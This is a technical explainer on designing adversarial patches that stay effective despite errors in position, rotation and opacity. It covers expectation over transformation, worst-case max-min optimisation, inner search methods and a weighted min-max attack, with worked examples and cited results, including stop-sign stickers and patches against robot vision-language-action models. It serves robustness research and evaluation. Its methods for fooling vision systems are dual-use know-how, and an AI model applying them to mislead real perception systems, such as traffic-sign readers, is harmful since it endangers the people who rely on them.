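# Adversarial patches that tolerate errors in position, rotation and translucency: worst-case optimisation over attack parameters

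## Adversarial patches, placement errors and averaging over transformations

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose content someone has chosen to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output. It may be a block of pixels pasted into a digital picture or a sticker photographed as part of a scene. A patch often stops working when it is a few pixels out of position, rotated by a few degrees, or more translucent than its designer intended. People who test models therefore need to know how much error a patch tolerates. An attack that fails after a small shift is weak evidence that a model is at risk, and testing a model only against such attacks shows little about its robustness.

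### The blending formula

The simplest model to attack is an image classifier. It takes an image x, an array of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Because the classifier is differentiable, training and the attack can both use gradients. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.

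The attacker tries to maximise an attack objective J, a number that is higher the closer the attack is to success. If the attacker wants the classifier to output a particular wrong class y\*, a common choice is J = log P(y\* | x'), where P(y\* | x') is the probability that the classifier gives to y\* on the altered image x'. Some papers minimise a loss instead, which only flips the sign.

The altered image comes from blending the patch into the original, pixel by pixel:

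x' = (1 − a m) x + a m p

Here p holds the patch's colours, m is a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and a is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully opaque). Translucency is 1 − a. The image is unchanged outside the patch, and inside it a pixel x becomes (1 − a)x + a p. For example, if the patch has the value 0.9 at some pixel and the background there is 0.2, the result is 0.9 for a fully opaque patch, 0.76 at an opacity of 0.8, and 0.69 if the opacity slips to 0.7. On a brighter background of 0.6, the patch with opacity 0.7 gives 0.81, so the colours of a translucent patch depend on where it lands.

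Most patch papers fix the opacity a at 1 and drop it from the formula. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on traffic signs, defines the blend with only a mask of zeros and ones. A few attacks use partial opacity, for instance with dots that fade from the centre outward.

Position and angle have no letters of their own in the formula. They enter through m and p, since moving or turning the patch means moving or turning both arrays before the blend. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, who attack palmprint recognition, write the step out. Given a rotation angle r, a size factor s and a shift (t_x, t_y), a point of the patch with coordinates (u, v) lands at the point (u', v'), where

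u' = s (u cos r − v sin r) + t_x

v' = s (u sin r + v cos r) + t_y

They warp the patch and its mask together by this rule, then blend as before. Because the warp is differentiable, gradients reach r, s, t_x and t_y as well as the patch's colours, which makes it possible to search for good or bad placements.

Those numbers, together with the opacity and, where stated, the pixel colours, are the attack parameters. Errors in them can be compared despite their different units. The corner of a square patch 50 pixels wide lies about 35 pixels from its centre, so a rotation error of 5 degrees moves the corner by about 3 pixels, as far as a small sideways shift of the patch would.

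### Sources of jitter

Jitter is a small unintended change in the attack parameters between design and use. Some jitter comes from placing the patch by hand, which shifts or tilts it relative to the object underneath. The camera also causes jitter, because its distance changes the patch's size in the image and its angle turns and foreshortens the patch. Lighting changes the colours that reach the sensor.

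Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, considered these conditions for road signs. A car approaching a sign photographs it from a continuously changing distance and angle. Weather and lighting vary, debris may cover part of the lens or the sign, and colours are never reproduced exactly. The background changes with the viewpoint, so an attacker cannot rely on it staying fixed. The paper's alignment function ties the altered region to the sign, so that the two turn together in the image. The team optimised over real photographs of signs under varied conditions as well as synthetic variations, because synthetic ones may miss physical effects. They also noticed that the mask's position on the sign affected how well the attack worked.

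One of their checks approximates a placement error. In the main tests they cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had during the optimisation. They then repeated the test for one sticker pattern with a partly random crop that kept at least most of the sign in view. In stationary tests, the rate at which the stickers produced the intended wrong label fell from 100% to an average of 70% on their first classifier, trained on US signs, and from 80% to 60% on their second, trained mainly on German signs. These are small classifiers from 2017, so the figures don't carry over to current models, but the drops show why a test with perfect alignment overstates an attack's success rate.

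### Expectation over transformation

The usual answer to jitter is to design the patch for many conditions at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version expectation over transformation, or EOT. They were altering whole images and the surfaces of 3D objects, without confining the change to a patch. Instead of maximising the objective for one fixed image, they chose a distribution T of transformations t, such as random rotations and shifts, and maximised the mean:

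E over t drawn from T of [ log P(y\* | t(x')) ]

minus a penalty on how different the altered image looks, itself averaged over the same transformations. This is the average-case objective.

Nobody can compute the mean exactly, since there are endlessly many rotations and shifts. But the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so a sample will do. At each step the program draws N transformations, applies them, computes the gradient for each result by differentiating back through the transformation, and averages:

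gradient ≈ (1/N) × [ ∇J(t₁) + ∇J(t₂) + … + ∇J(t_N) ]

It moves the pixels a little in that direction, clips any value outside the range 0 to 1, and draws new transformations for the next step. This is the simplest form of the projected gradient method, which takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest allowed point.

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues randomly sampled rotations within 22.5 degrees, sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, and any shift that kept the image in the frame, along with brightness changes and added noise. They made 1,000 altered images to fool Inception-v3, a standard classifier at the time, and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong class in 96.4% of them. Wider distributions generally required larger and more visible changes to the image. Athalye and colleagues also note that the method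 gives no guarantee for any view outside the chosen distribution.

The original adversarial patch came out of the same idea within months. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, defined an operator A(p, x, l, t) that transforms the patch p by t, for instance by scaling and rotating it, and pastes it into the image x at location l. In the terms of the blending formula this is the case a = 1, with l and t already worked into m and p. They then solved

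p̂ = arg max over p of E over x, t, l of [ log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

"Adversarial Patch" averages over images as well as placements, so the patch does not depend on a particular scene. In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once a patch lay beside the banana. To measure success, the paper pasted the patch at random locations in 400 randomly chosen test images for each patch size and reported the share classified as the target class. The caption to the printed patch in the appendix recommends keeping it within 20 degrees of upright, so its tolerance of rotation was limited.

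### Sampling ranges in 2025 and 2026

Averaging remains common practice. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, a paper on evaluating patches in reconstructed real scenes, write that methods for generating physical patches "commonly use" EOT. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, apply it to patches meant to stop a classifier from recognising a person. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, apply it to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. The ranges differ a good deal:

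| Work | Rotation | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | within 22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 | anywhere in the frame |
| Cools and colleagues | within 20° | 0.25 to 1.25 | random |
| Ji and colleagues | within 15° | 0.9 to 1.1 | fixed to the sign's edge |
| Yuan and Zhang | within 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | shifts up to 12 pixels |
| Pang and colleagues | within 30°, in 80% of draws | fixed, 5% of the image | random |

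Each optimisation step uses only a few samples. Ji and colleagues average over 4 and explain that more would improve robustness but increase computation proportionally. Pang and colleagues use 8, as do Yuan and Zhang.

Three papers that all describe their method as EOT also differ in which changes they average over. Ji and colleagues blend the patch into a ring fitted to the edge of the sign, then rotate and rescale the finished picture. Their average therefore allows for a tilted camera but not for a sticker placed crookedly on the sign. Pang and colleagues transform the patch before pasting it, so it moves relative to the scene. In the palmprint attack of Liu and colleagues, a small network picks the patch's angle, size and shift for each input, within set bounds, and the random draws cover only changes such as fluctuating light and sensor noise. Checking a claim of robustness to rotation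 therefore requires knowing which angles the average covered and whether the patch rotated alone or with the whole picture.

Random placement also makes an attack's effect harder to measure, because a patch can do harm just by covering something. When Pang and colleagues tested a plain grey patch as a control on OpenVLA, one of the robot models they attacked, it cut the average success rate on simulated tasks from 68.75% to 48.15%. An attack's average over random positions therefore means little without a comparison to that baseline.

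### Good averages with failing settings

A patch that fails at a few settings can still score well on average. Eykholt and colleagues list their road-sign results for every setting, with one photograph for each of 15 combinations of distance and angle. Against their second classifier, the sticker attack meant to turn a stop sign into a speed limit of 80 succeeded in 12 of the 15, the 80% mentioned above. In two of the three failures, the classifier correctly read the sign as "Stop". One was at 10 feet and 15 degrees, with 75% confidence, although at the same distance the attack worked head-on with 98% confidence and at 30 degrees with 77%. The other was at 15 feet and 15 degrees, with 90% confidence, although the attack worked with 98% confidence head-on at the same distance and with 97% at the same angle from 20 feet. Failures can therefore occur in small pockets between settings where the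 attack appears reliable, though one photograph per setting is thin evidence about any single pocket.

Their graffiti-style stickers showed a different pattern on the first classifier. They succeeded in 10 of 15 settings overall (66.67%), but the rate varied with distance, from 1 in 5 at 5 feet to 9 in 10 at 10 feet or farther.

An average also hides the spread between patches. For their simulated 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues report a mean success of 83.4% with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a "long left tail", a minority of objects that did much worse than the rest. Cools and colleagues give one success rate for each of four models, from 40.04% to 99.97%, over randomly placed patches. A rate of 40% could mean that the patch works two times in five wherever it lands, or that it nearly always works in some places and nearly never in others, and the difference matters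 to a defender.

The optimisation can also overlook settings where a patch fails, and how badly it does so depends on what is averaged. Suppose there are 100 equally likely settings. Patch A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in 95 of them and 0.02 in the other five, while patch B gives it 0.85 in all of them. A has the higher mean probability, 0.94 against 0.85, despite its five failures. Athalye and colleagues and Brown and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in their objectives, which penalises near-zero values heavily, and B has the higher mean log-probability. But if A failed in only two settings, its mean log-probability would be higher than B's, and the optimisation would favour a patch with two failures over one with none. Ji and colleagues average the raw score of the true class and Cools and colleagues its raw probability, so their objectives lack even this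 limited correction.

Small samples add to the problem. If the patch fails in 2 of 100 settings, about 85% of updates that sample 8 settings include neither of them, and their gradients carry no information about the failure. The failing settings do turn up over thousands of steps, but each is then usually one of the eight draws being averaged.

Yuan and Zhang propose reporting a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds, instead of a single success rate. When designing a patch, one can also replace the mean score with the patch's result under the jitter that harms it most, chosen from a stated set such as shifts of up to 3 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and opacity changes of up to 0.1. Maximising this worst-case score is a max-min problem.

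## The nested worst-case problem and how projected gradients solve it

Write θ for the attack parameters the designer controls, for example a patch's horizontal position, vertical position and angle. Write δ for the jitter in those parameters and Δ for the jitter set, which holds every error the patch has to survive. The patch then appears in the image with parameters θ + δ instead of θ, and the designer's problem is

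maximise over θ: W(θ), where W(θ) = minimum over δ in Δ of J(θ + δ)

The worst-case objective W is the lowest value of J over δ for a fixed θ. The inner problem is to find the δ that gives this value, and the outer problem is to change θ to raise it. The problems are nested because evaluating W at even a single θ requires an inner search.

### Order of play, sign and the place of the jitter

In a max-min problem, the designer must choose θ before the error occurs. Swapping the max and the min gives a different problem, in which the designer knows the error in advance. If the patch is going to land 2 pixels too far right, the designer can aim 2 pixels to the left and lose nothing. The swapped value is never lower than the max-min value, so reporting it could overstate how well a patch tolerates errors.

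Many papers write min-max where this problem has max-min. Machine-learning researchers usually work with a loss L that they want to lower, and if L = −J, raising the minimum of J is the same as lowering the maximum of L. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the best-known version. They trained image classifiers to withstand small changes to every pixel by solving

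minimise over w: average over training images of [ maximum over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

where w stands for the classifier's weights, y for the correct label and S for the allowed pixel changes. They trace formulations of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The defender is the outer player in their problem and the attacker the inner one. With patches the attacker moves to the outside, and the inside goes to accidental errors, which the designer treats as if an opponent had chosen them.

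When the patch must tolerate only K settings, the problem has an equivalent form, which *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives for losses. In terms of J, the designer maximises a number t while keeping J at or above t in all K settings. The final t, unlike the mean of J, is a lower bound on J in every setting.

In the formula above, the designer chooses a placement and the jitter shifts it, but jitter does not always act on the numbers that the designer optimises. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), about neural networks that guide autonomous multirotors (small drones), optimises a patch's scale, rotation and shift as well as its pixels, whereas earlier work chose the scale, rotation and shift at random. Putting a minimum over small errors in scale, rotation and shift inside its objective would give the problem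 above.

More often the designer optimises the pattern p and the jitter affects how it appears in the image. With the operator A that Brown and colleagues used to paste a patch into an image, and an intended placement t₀, the problem becomes

maximise over p: minimum over δ in Δ of J(A(p, x, t₀ + δ))

This is expectation over transformation with the mean replaced by a minimum. The errors can also affect the patch's colours, in which case the inner problem is to find the most harmful small change to its pixels. For a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels, that search has 7,500 unknowns, one for each colour value, while a search over position and angle has three. The number of unknowns largely determines which search method works.

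### A patch with one parameter

Suppose a patch can only slide along a line, so its single attack parameter is a position s, in pixels, and

J(s) = max(0, 10 − 4|s|, 7 − 0.5|s − 12|)

The graph has a narrow peak of height 10 at position 0 and a broad hill of height 7 at position 12. They meet in a valley at s = 2, where J = 2. If shifts of up to ε pixels can occur, W(s) is the lowest value of J within ε pixels of s.

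For ε up to 2, the worst case is 10 − 4ε at position 0 and 7 − 0.5ε at position 12. The average over uniformly distributed shifts is 10 − 2ε at position 0 and 7 − 0.25ε at position 12.

| Shifts up to | Worst case at 0 | Worst case at 12 | Average at 0 | Average at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.75 | 9 | 6.875 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |

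Setting the formulas equal shows that position 12 has the better worst case once the maximum shift exceeds 6/7 of a pixel, but the better average only once it exceeds 12/7. Between those values, for instance at shifts of up to 1 pixel, the two objectives lead to different positions. The average suits a designer who needs the patch to work as often as possible, and the minimum suits one who needs it to work every time.

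Choosing position 12 lowers J without jitter from 10 to 7. In return, it raises the worst case by 4 for shifts of up to 2 pixels, but by only 0.5 for shifts of up to 1 pixel. If the real shifts never exceed half a pixel, the patch is worse in every respect. The jitter set therefore matters as much as the optimisation, and it has to come from measurements of real errors. Averaging also involves a trade-off. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that patches optimised over a wider range of angles had a lower peak performance but a higher average.

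The example also shows how much the order of play matters. With shifts of up to 2 pixels, the best worst-case value is 6 if the designer chooses first. A designer who knew each shift beforehand could always cancel it and land on the narrow peak, for a value of 10.

### Running the two searches by hand

The inner search looks for the shift that does most harm, so it moves δ downhill on J and then returns it to the allowed range:

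δ ← clip( δ − η J′(s + δ), −ε, ε )

Here η is the step size, J′ is the slope, and clip replaces a value beyond either limit with that limit. Cevher (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* that researchers call this method projected gradient descent even when they use it to increase a loss.

Suppose ε = 2 and η = 0.25, with the patch at position 0. The natural starting point, δ = 0, is the top of the peak. The slope of a smooth peak is zero at its top, and automatic differentiation software typically returns zero at the tip of a sharp one. The search therefore stays at δ = 0 and returns 10 as the worst case, when the true value is 2. Starting at δ = 0.1 avoids this problem. The slope there is −4, so δ moves to 1.1 and then to 2.1, which the clip reduces to 2, where J = 2.

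This failure is typical, because ordinary optimisation drives a patch towards this kind of flat top. Mądry and colleagues started their inner search from a random point around the original image. They also stepped by the sign of the slope instead of its value, and found that this made the step size easier to choose. At position 12 the slope is only 0.5, so plain steps with η = 0.25 need 16 moves to get from 0.1 to the limit of 2. Sign steps of half a pixel need four moves at either position.

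A random start can still miss the worst case. If the patch is placed at position 1, it may land anywhere from −1 to 3, and the most harmful landing point is the valley at 2. But a search that starts between −1 and 0 moves downhill to the left until the clip stops it at −1, where it returns 6. A uniformly random start has a one in four chance of failing this way. The chance that four independent starts all fail is only 1 in 256, so the usual practice is to run several and keep the lowest value.

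An incomplete inner search can overstate the patch's tolerance but never understate it, because every jitter it evaluates gives a value of J at or above the true minimum. The reliability of a reported worst case therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for it.

The outer search can also get stuck. With shifts of up to 2 pixels, W equals 2 everywhere between positions 0 and 4, since from any of those positions some allowed shift puts the patch in the valley. An ascent that starts at 0 stalls because small moves leave the worst landing point unchanged. W rises steadily from position 4 to its maximum of 6 at position 12, but nothing on the plateau indicates this. With shifts of up to 1 pixel, the ascent also stays at 0, but this time because W has a local maximum of 6 there, slightly below the 6.5 at position 12.

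Restarts solve both cases. If the designer draws starting positions uniformly between 0 and 20 and allows for shifts of up to 2 pixels, each start has a one in five chance of landing on the plateau and otherwise leads to position 12. The probability that five starts all land on the plateau is 1 in 3,125.

### Shifts, angle and opacity together

A real patch can have errors in position, angle and opacity at once. No published paper appears to solve this joint problem, but its parts are standard in separate lines of work and are easy to combine.

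The units come first. Suppose the jitter set allows shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, rotations of up to 5 degrees and opacity errors of up to 0.1. A step of 0.5 in raw units would cover a sixth of the shift limit, a tenth of the angle limit and five times the opacity limit. Four scaled variables, each between −1 and 1, remove the mismatch:

shifts = 3u₁ and 3u₂ pixels, angle = 5u₃ degrees, opacity = a + 0.1u₄

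The projection back onto the jitter set then clips each u to the range from −1 to 1. Opacity cannot exceed 1, so errors can only make a patch designed to be fully opaque more translucent.

The inner search also needs the slope of J along each variable. For opacity, the derivative of the blending formula with respect to a is m(p − x). Multiplying this by the slope of J at each pixel and summing over the image gives the slope of J along a.

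Shifts and rotations need one more ingredient, because a moved pixel rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, write out the usual remedy, bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, the program applies the inverse transformation to find the point in the old image that the pixel came from. It then mixes the old pixels around that point, giving each the weight

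max(0, 1 − |horizontal distance|) × max(0, 1 − |vertical distance|)

At most four pixels have a weight above zero. The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives gradients with respect to the shifts and the angle.

Interpolation can erase fine patterns. If a row of the patch alternates between 0.9 and 0.3, a half-pixel shift averages neighbours and turns the whole row into a uniform 0.6, while a whole-pixel shift only swaps the two values. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts and no rotation will therefore miss the blurring. The slope also depends only on adjacent pixels, and in such a row its sign flips from one pixel to the next, so it carries little information about what a shift of 3 pixels would do.

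Errors in different parameters also add up. Shifting a 50-pixel-wide patch by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically moves its corners by 4.2 pixels. Rotating it by 5 degrees can add about 3 more, so a corner can move by more than 7 pixels in total.

With four variables, several inner searches are computationally feasible. The last column below compares the computation needed for one outer step with that for an ordinary step, which runs the model once and computes one gradient. The comparison assumes that a model run and a gradient take the same amount of computation.

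| Inner search | Model runs | What it can miss | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 corners of the jitter set | 16 | any minimum away from the corners | about 8 |
| Grid with 5 values per variable | 625 | dips narrower than 1.5 pixels, 2.5 degrees or 0.05 in opacity | about 310 |
| 10 gradient steps from each of 4 starts | 40, plus 40 gradients | dips that no start leads into | about 40 |

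Checking only the corners is exact if J is concave over the jitter set (curved like a dome), since the lowest point of a dome over a box is always at a corner. Real objectives are not guaranteed to be concave. In the sliding example with the patch at position 1, the two extreme shifts give 6 and 2.5, but the true minimum, 2, occurs at a shift between them. Still, checking the corners takes about as much computation as averaging over 8 random transformations, the sample size that Pang and colleagues and Yuan and Zhang use, so computation alone is no reason to prefer the average.

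Adding size and brightness to the parameters expands the grid to 15,625 points but raises the number of corners only to 64. For errors in thousands of pixel colours, checking every grid point or corner is impossible, so gradients are the only practical choice.

### Why grid search beat gradients for rotations and translations

The strongest evidence on these searches comes from an experiment without patches. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how often a classifier could be fooled by rotating whole images up to 30 degrees and shifting them up to about 10% of their width. They compared three ways of finding the worst combination. Grid search tried all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The gradient method took 200 projected steps from a random start. Random search drew 10 combinations and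 kept the worst.

They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The figures are the accuracy of classifiers trained in the ordinary way, so a lower number means the search found more harmful transformations.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
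| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR10, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random draw, and on ImageNet they did only slightly better. An ImageNet classifier trained on randomly rotated and shifted images had 66.05% accuracy under the gradient search and 65.96% on the original images, so testing it only with gradients would have suggested that rotations and shifts did not reduce its accuracy. The grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

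Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of shift and angle to find out why, and found many low local maxima, where a gradient search stops early. MNIST had fewer of these but had large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled an ImageNet classifier also formed separate ranges, with angles between them that did not fool it.

The starting point matters much less for pixel-level errors. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, so one run is about as good as another. Against their robustly trained MNIST classifier, going from 1 start to 20 lowered the measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, and also raising the steps from 40 to 100 lowered it to 89.3%. These drops are small compared with the gap of 60 percentage points between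 gradient and grid search on CIFAR10. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that local maxima are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because there are so few parameters.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most harmful rotations and translations. In some experiments, enlarging the grid from 775 to 7,500 points lowered accuracy only slightly. A moderately dense grid therefore seems to come close to the true worst case, at least for three parameters and the small classifiers of that time.

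Moving a patch a few pixels against a fixed scene differs from moving the whole picture, and a jitter set of 5 degrees is much smaller than one of 30. The objective may well be smoother over so small a range, and gradients may do better. But an optimiser has tuned the patch's detail closely to the model, so a small shift may affect a patch more than a photograph. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for patches, and until someone does, a gradient search alone is weak evidence that a patch tolerates placement errors.

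The same experiments also give a reason to test different kinds of error together. With the grid, shifts alone reduced the CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy to 66.17% and rotations alone to 24.71%, but the two together reduced it to 2.80%. A patch that passes separate tests for shift, rotation and opacity could likewise fail when all three are slightly off.

Even a crude inner search can help during optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier on a random transformation of each image and another on the worst of ten random transformations. Against a grid search, the first classifier's accuracy was 32.90% and the second's was 52.76%. The second was also more accurate on the original images, at 76.14% against 65.96%. Its training took about six times as long as normal, because each step needed ten model runs and one gradient instead of one of each. They used the full grid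 only for evaluation, where it runs once. A patch designer can likewise use a quick inner search at each of thousands of outer steps and a thorough one for the published figure.

### The outer gradient at the worst jitter

Once the inner search has found a worst jitter δ\*, the outer step requires the slope of W with respect to θ. The slope seems hard to calculate because changing θ also changes which jitter is worst, but the usual procedure ignores that change. It treats δ\* as a constant, computes the gradient of J with respect to θ at θ + δ\*, and takes a projected step uphill.

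Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which this is right. If the jitter set is closed and bounded, J has a continuous gradient, and exactly one jitter is the worst, then

∇W(θ) = ∇J(θ + δ\*), with δ\* held fixed

This follows from the chain rule. A change in θ affects W directly and also by moving δ\*. If δ\* lies inside the jitter set, it is at a minimum of J, where the slope along δ is zero, so a small movement of δ\* does not change J to first order. If δ\* lies on the boundary and J would fall further beyond it, δ\* stays on the boundary and the second effect is again zero. In the sliding example with shifts of up to 2 pixels, the worst shift from position 11 is 2 pixels to the left, to position 9. The slope of J there is 0.5, which matches the slope of W(s) = 0.5s.

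The theorem requires the jitter that is worst overall, not just a local minimum. In the earlier example, the patch is at position 1 and the inner search is stuck at −1. The slope there is 4, so the outer step moves the patch right, say to position 1.5. Another inner search that starts left of the peak now stops at −0.5 and returns 8. The computed worst case has risen from 6 to 8, but the true worst case is still 2 and the nominal strength has dropped from 6 to 4. Also evaluating δ = 0 would expose the error here, because no worst case can exceed the value at zero jitter. This takes one extra model run.

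Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their problem does not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, since their networks have kinks and their inner search is only approximate. They argue that if the search finds a local optimum, the theorem still applies to a smaller set of errors within which that optimum is the worst, so an outer step makes progress against that set. A patch would then become tolerant of the jitter that the search can find, but not necessarily of the rest. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the outer gradient can mislead when the inner solution is far from optimal, and that people commonly stop the inner search early to save time. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) has the same reservation about the theorem but adds that such training works well in practice, at least against the type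 of error it trained on.

A separate difficulty arises when several jitters tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues had derived from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one of the worst points gives a direction that improves the worst case. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this direction can fail, whatever the step size. Cevher's slides give a counterexample in which the loss f(x) is the maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1, which is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, which suggests that lowering x will lower f, yet f rises in both directions from 0. The original proof showed that a step along the gradient raises the loss and assumed that a step the opposite way lowers it. When there is a tie, a different δ can become the maximiser as soon as x moves.

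Suppose that a left tilt and a right tilt of a patch tie for worst, and that two numbers u and v describe small changes to the pattern. Let the changes add 3u + v to J under the left tilt and −u + v under the right tilt. The gradient for the left tilt is (3, 1). A step along it raises the left-tilt value by 10 and lowers the right-tilt value by 2, so the worst case gets worse. The right tilt is now the worst, and its gradient is (−1, 1). Three steps along that gradient bring the total changes for the left and right tilts to 8 and 0, then 6 and 2, then 4 and 4. The total change in the worst case goes from −2 to 0, 2 and then 4, so the zigzag eventually improves it.

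That may partly explain why, as Cevher notes, the flaw does not seem to matter much in practice. Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients of many worst points, which improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR10. They report that the ordinary method still did better for networks with the common combination of ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain this.

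In the tilt example, changing v alone raises both values. Weighting the two gradients by one quarter and three quarters gives this direction, since a quarter of (3, 1) plus three quarters of (−1, 1) is (0, 1). Equal weights give (1, 1), which leaves the right-tilt value, and therefore the worst case, unchanged. A strict minimum puts all the weight on one setting at each step, which makes the optimisation unstable in practice, according to Wang and colleagues.

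## Weighting the hardest transformations: the min-max attack of Wang and colleagues

An optimiser can avoid the jumps of a strict minimum by giving every setting a weight and moving the weights gradually towards the settings where the attack does worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built an attack this way in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (NeurIPS 2021, first version 2019). The attack changes every pixel of an image slightly instead of pasting in a patch. The altered image has to fool a classifier after each of several transformations, such as a flip or a crop.

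### The penalised objective

Suppose the list has K transformations. Let d be the change to the image and F_i(d) the attack's loss under transformation i. A low loss means a successful attack, so the signs are the reverse of those for J, and the problem is

minimise over d: maximum over w of [ w₁F₁(d) + … + w_K F_K(d) − (γ/2) ||w − 1/K||² ]

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The set of all weight vectors that meet these conditions is the probability simplex. For three transformations it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one transformation. The term ||w − 1/K||² is the sum of the squared differences between the weights and 1/K, so the penalty grows as the weights become less equal.

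With γ = 0 there is no penalty, and the weighted sum is largest when the transformation with the highest loss gets all the weight, which is the pure worst case. A very large γ penalises unequal weights so heavily that every weight stays near 1/K, and the objective becomes close to the plain average used in expectation over transformation.

In between, the best weights depend on how far apart the losses are. For two transformations, the weight on the harder one is 1/2 + (F₁ − F₂)/(2γ), up to a maximum of 1. If the losses differ by 2, the harder transformation gets a weight of 0.51 when γ is 100, 0.75 when γ is 4, and 1 when γ is 2 or less. For any number K of transformations, one gets all the weight if its loss exceeds every other loss by at least γ. The effect of γ therefore depends on the scale of the loss, and a value that works for one loss may be far too large or too small for another.

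Intermediate weights also help when two transformations tie for worst, because they blend the two gradients, as in the tilt example.

### One iteration with numbers

Each iteration changes d once and then w once. The step on d is

d ← project( d − α [ w₁∇F₁(d) + … + w_K∇F_K(d) ] )

where α is the step size. If no pixel value may change by more than 0.03, for example, the projection clips each change to that range and keeps the image between 0 and 1. With equal weights this is the update for the plain average.

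The step on w uses the losses at the new d. It moves each weight up the slope of the penalised objective, with its own step size β:

b_i = w_i + β [ F_i(d) − γ (w_i − 1/K) ]

The resulting numbers usually don't add up to 1, so the program projects them onto the simplex. It subtracts the same amount μ from each and replaces negative results with 0, choosing μ so that the total is 1. Wang and colleagues find μ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it.

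Take three transformations with γ = 3 and β = 0.1:

| | Transformation 1 | Transformation 2 | Transformation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Slope, F − γ(w − 1/3) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| b | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Weight after (μ = 0.30) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The values of b add up to 1.90 instead of 1, so we subtract μ = 0.30 from each of the three. Only the differences between the losses affect the resulting weights, because raising all three losses by 5 would raise every b and μ by 0.5.

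If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give b = 0.228, 0.447 and 1.225. Subtracting μ = 0.30 from each would make the first weight negative, so the projection sets it to 0 and raises μ to 0.336, which leaves weights of 0, 0.111 and 0.889. A transformation with zero weight does not affect the next step on d, so the program need not compute its gradient. The transformation can regain weight later if its loss rises.

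In a real run the losses change, because d is updated between the weight updates, mainly to improve the attack on the third transformation. The weights then shift in response. Wang and colleagues observed this when they applied the same method to four classifiers of handwritten digits at once, with one weight per classifier. The weight on one classifier rose to 0.45 early on and fell to 0.3 once the attack on it had improved.

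Changing the weights during the attack is useful in itself. With equal weights, the attack fooled all four classifiers on 48.17% of the images. Fixing the weights at their average final values from the min-max attack raised this to 77.84%, and letting them change during the attack raised it to 90.16%.

### The convergence result

Wang and colleagues take a convergence theorem from earlier work on min-max optimisation. Under this theorem, the distance from a stationary point, measured by the size of the gradient with respect to d and w, shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations. At a stationary point, no small allowed change to d or w improves that variable's side of the objective to first order.

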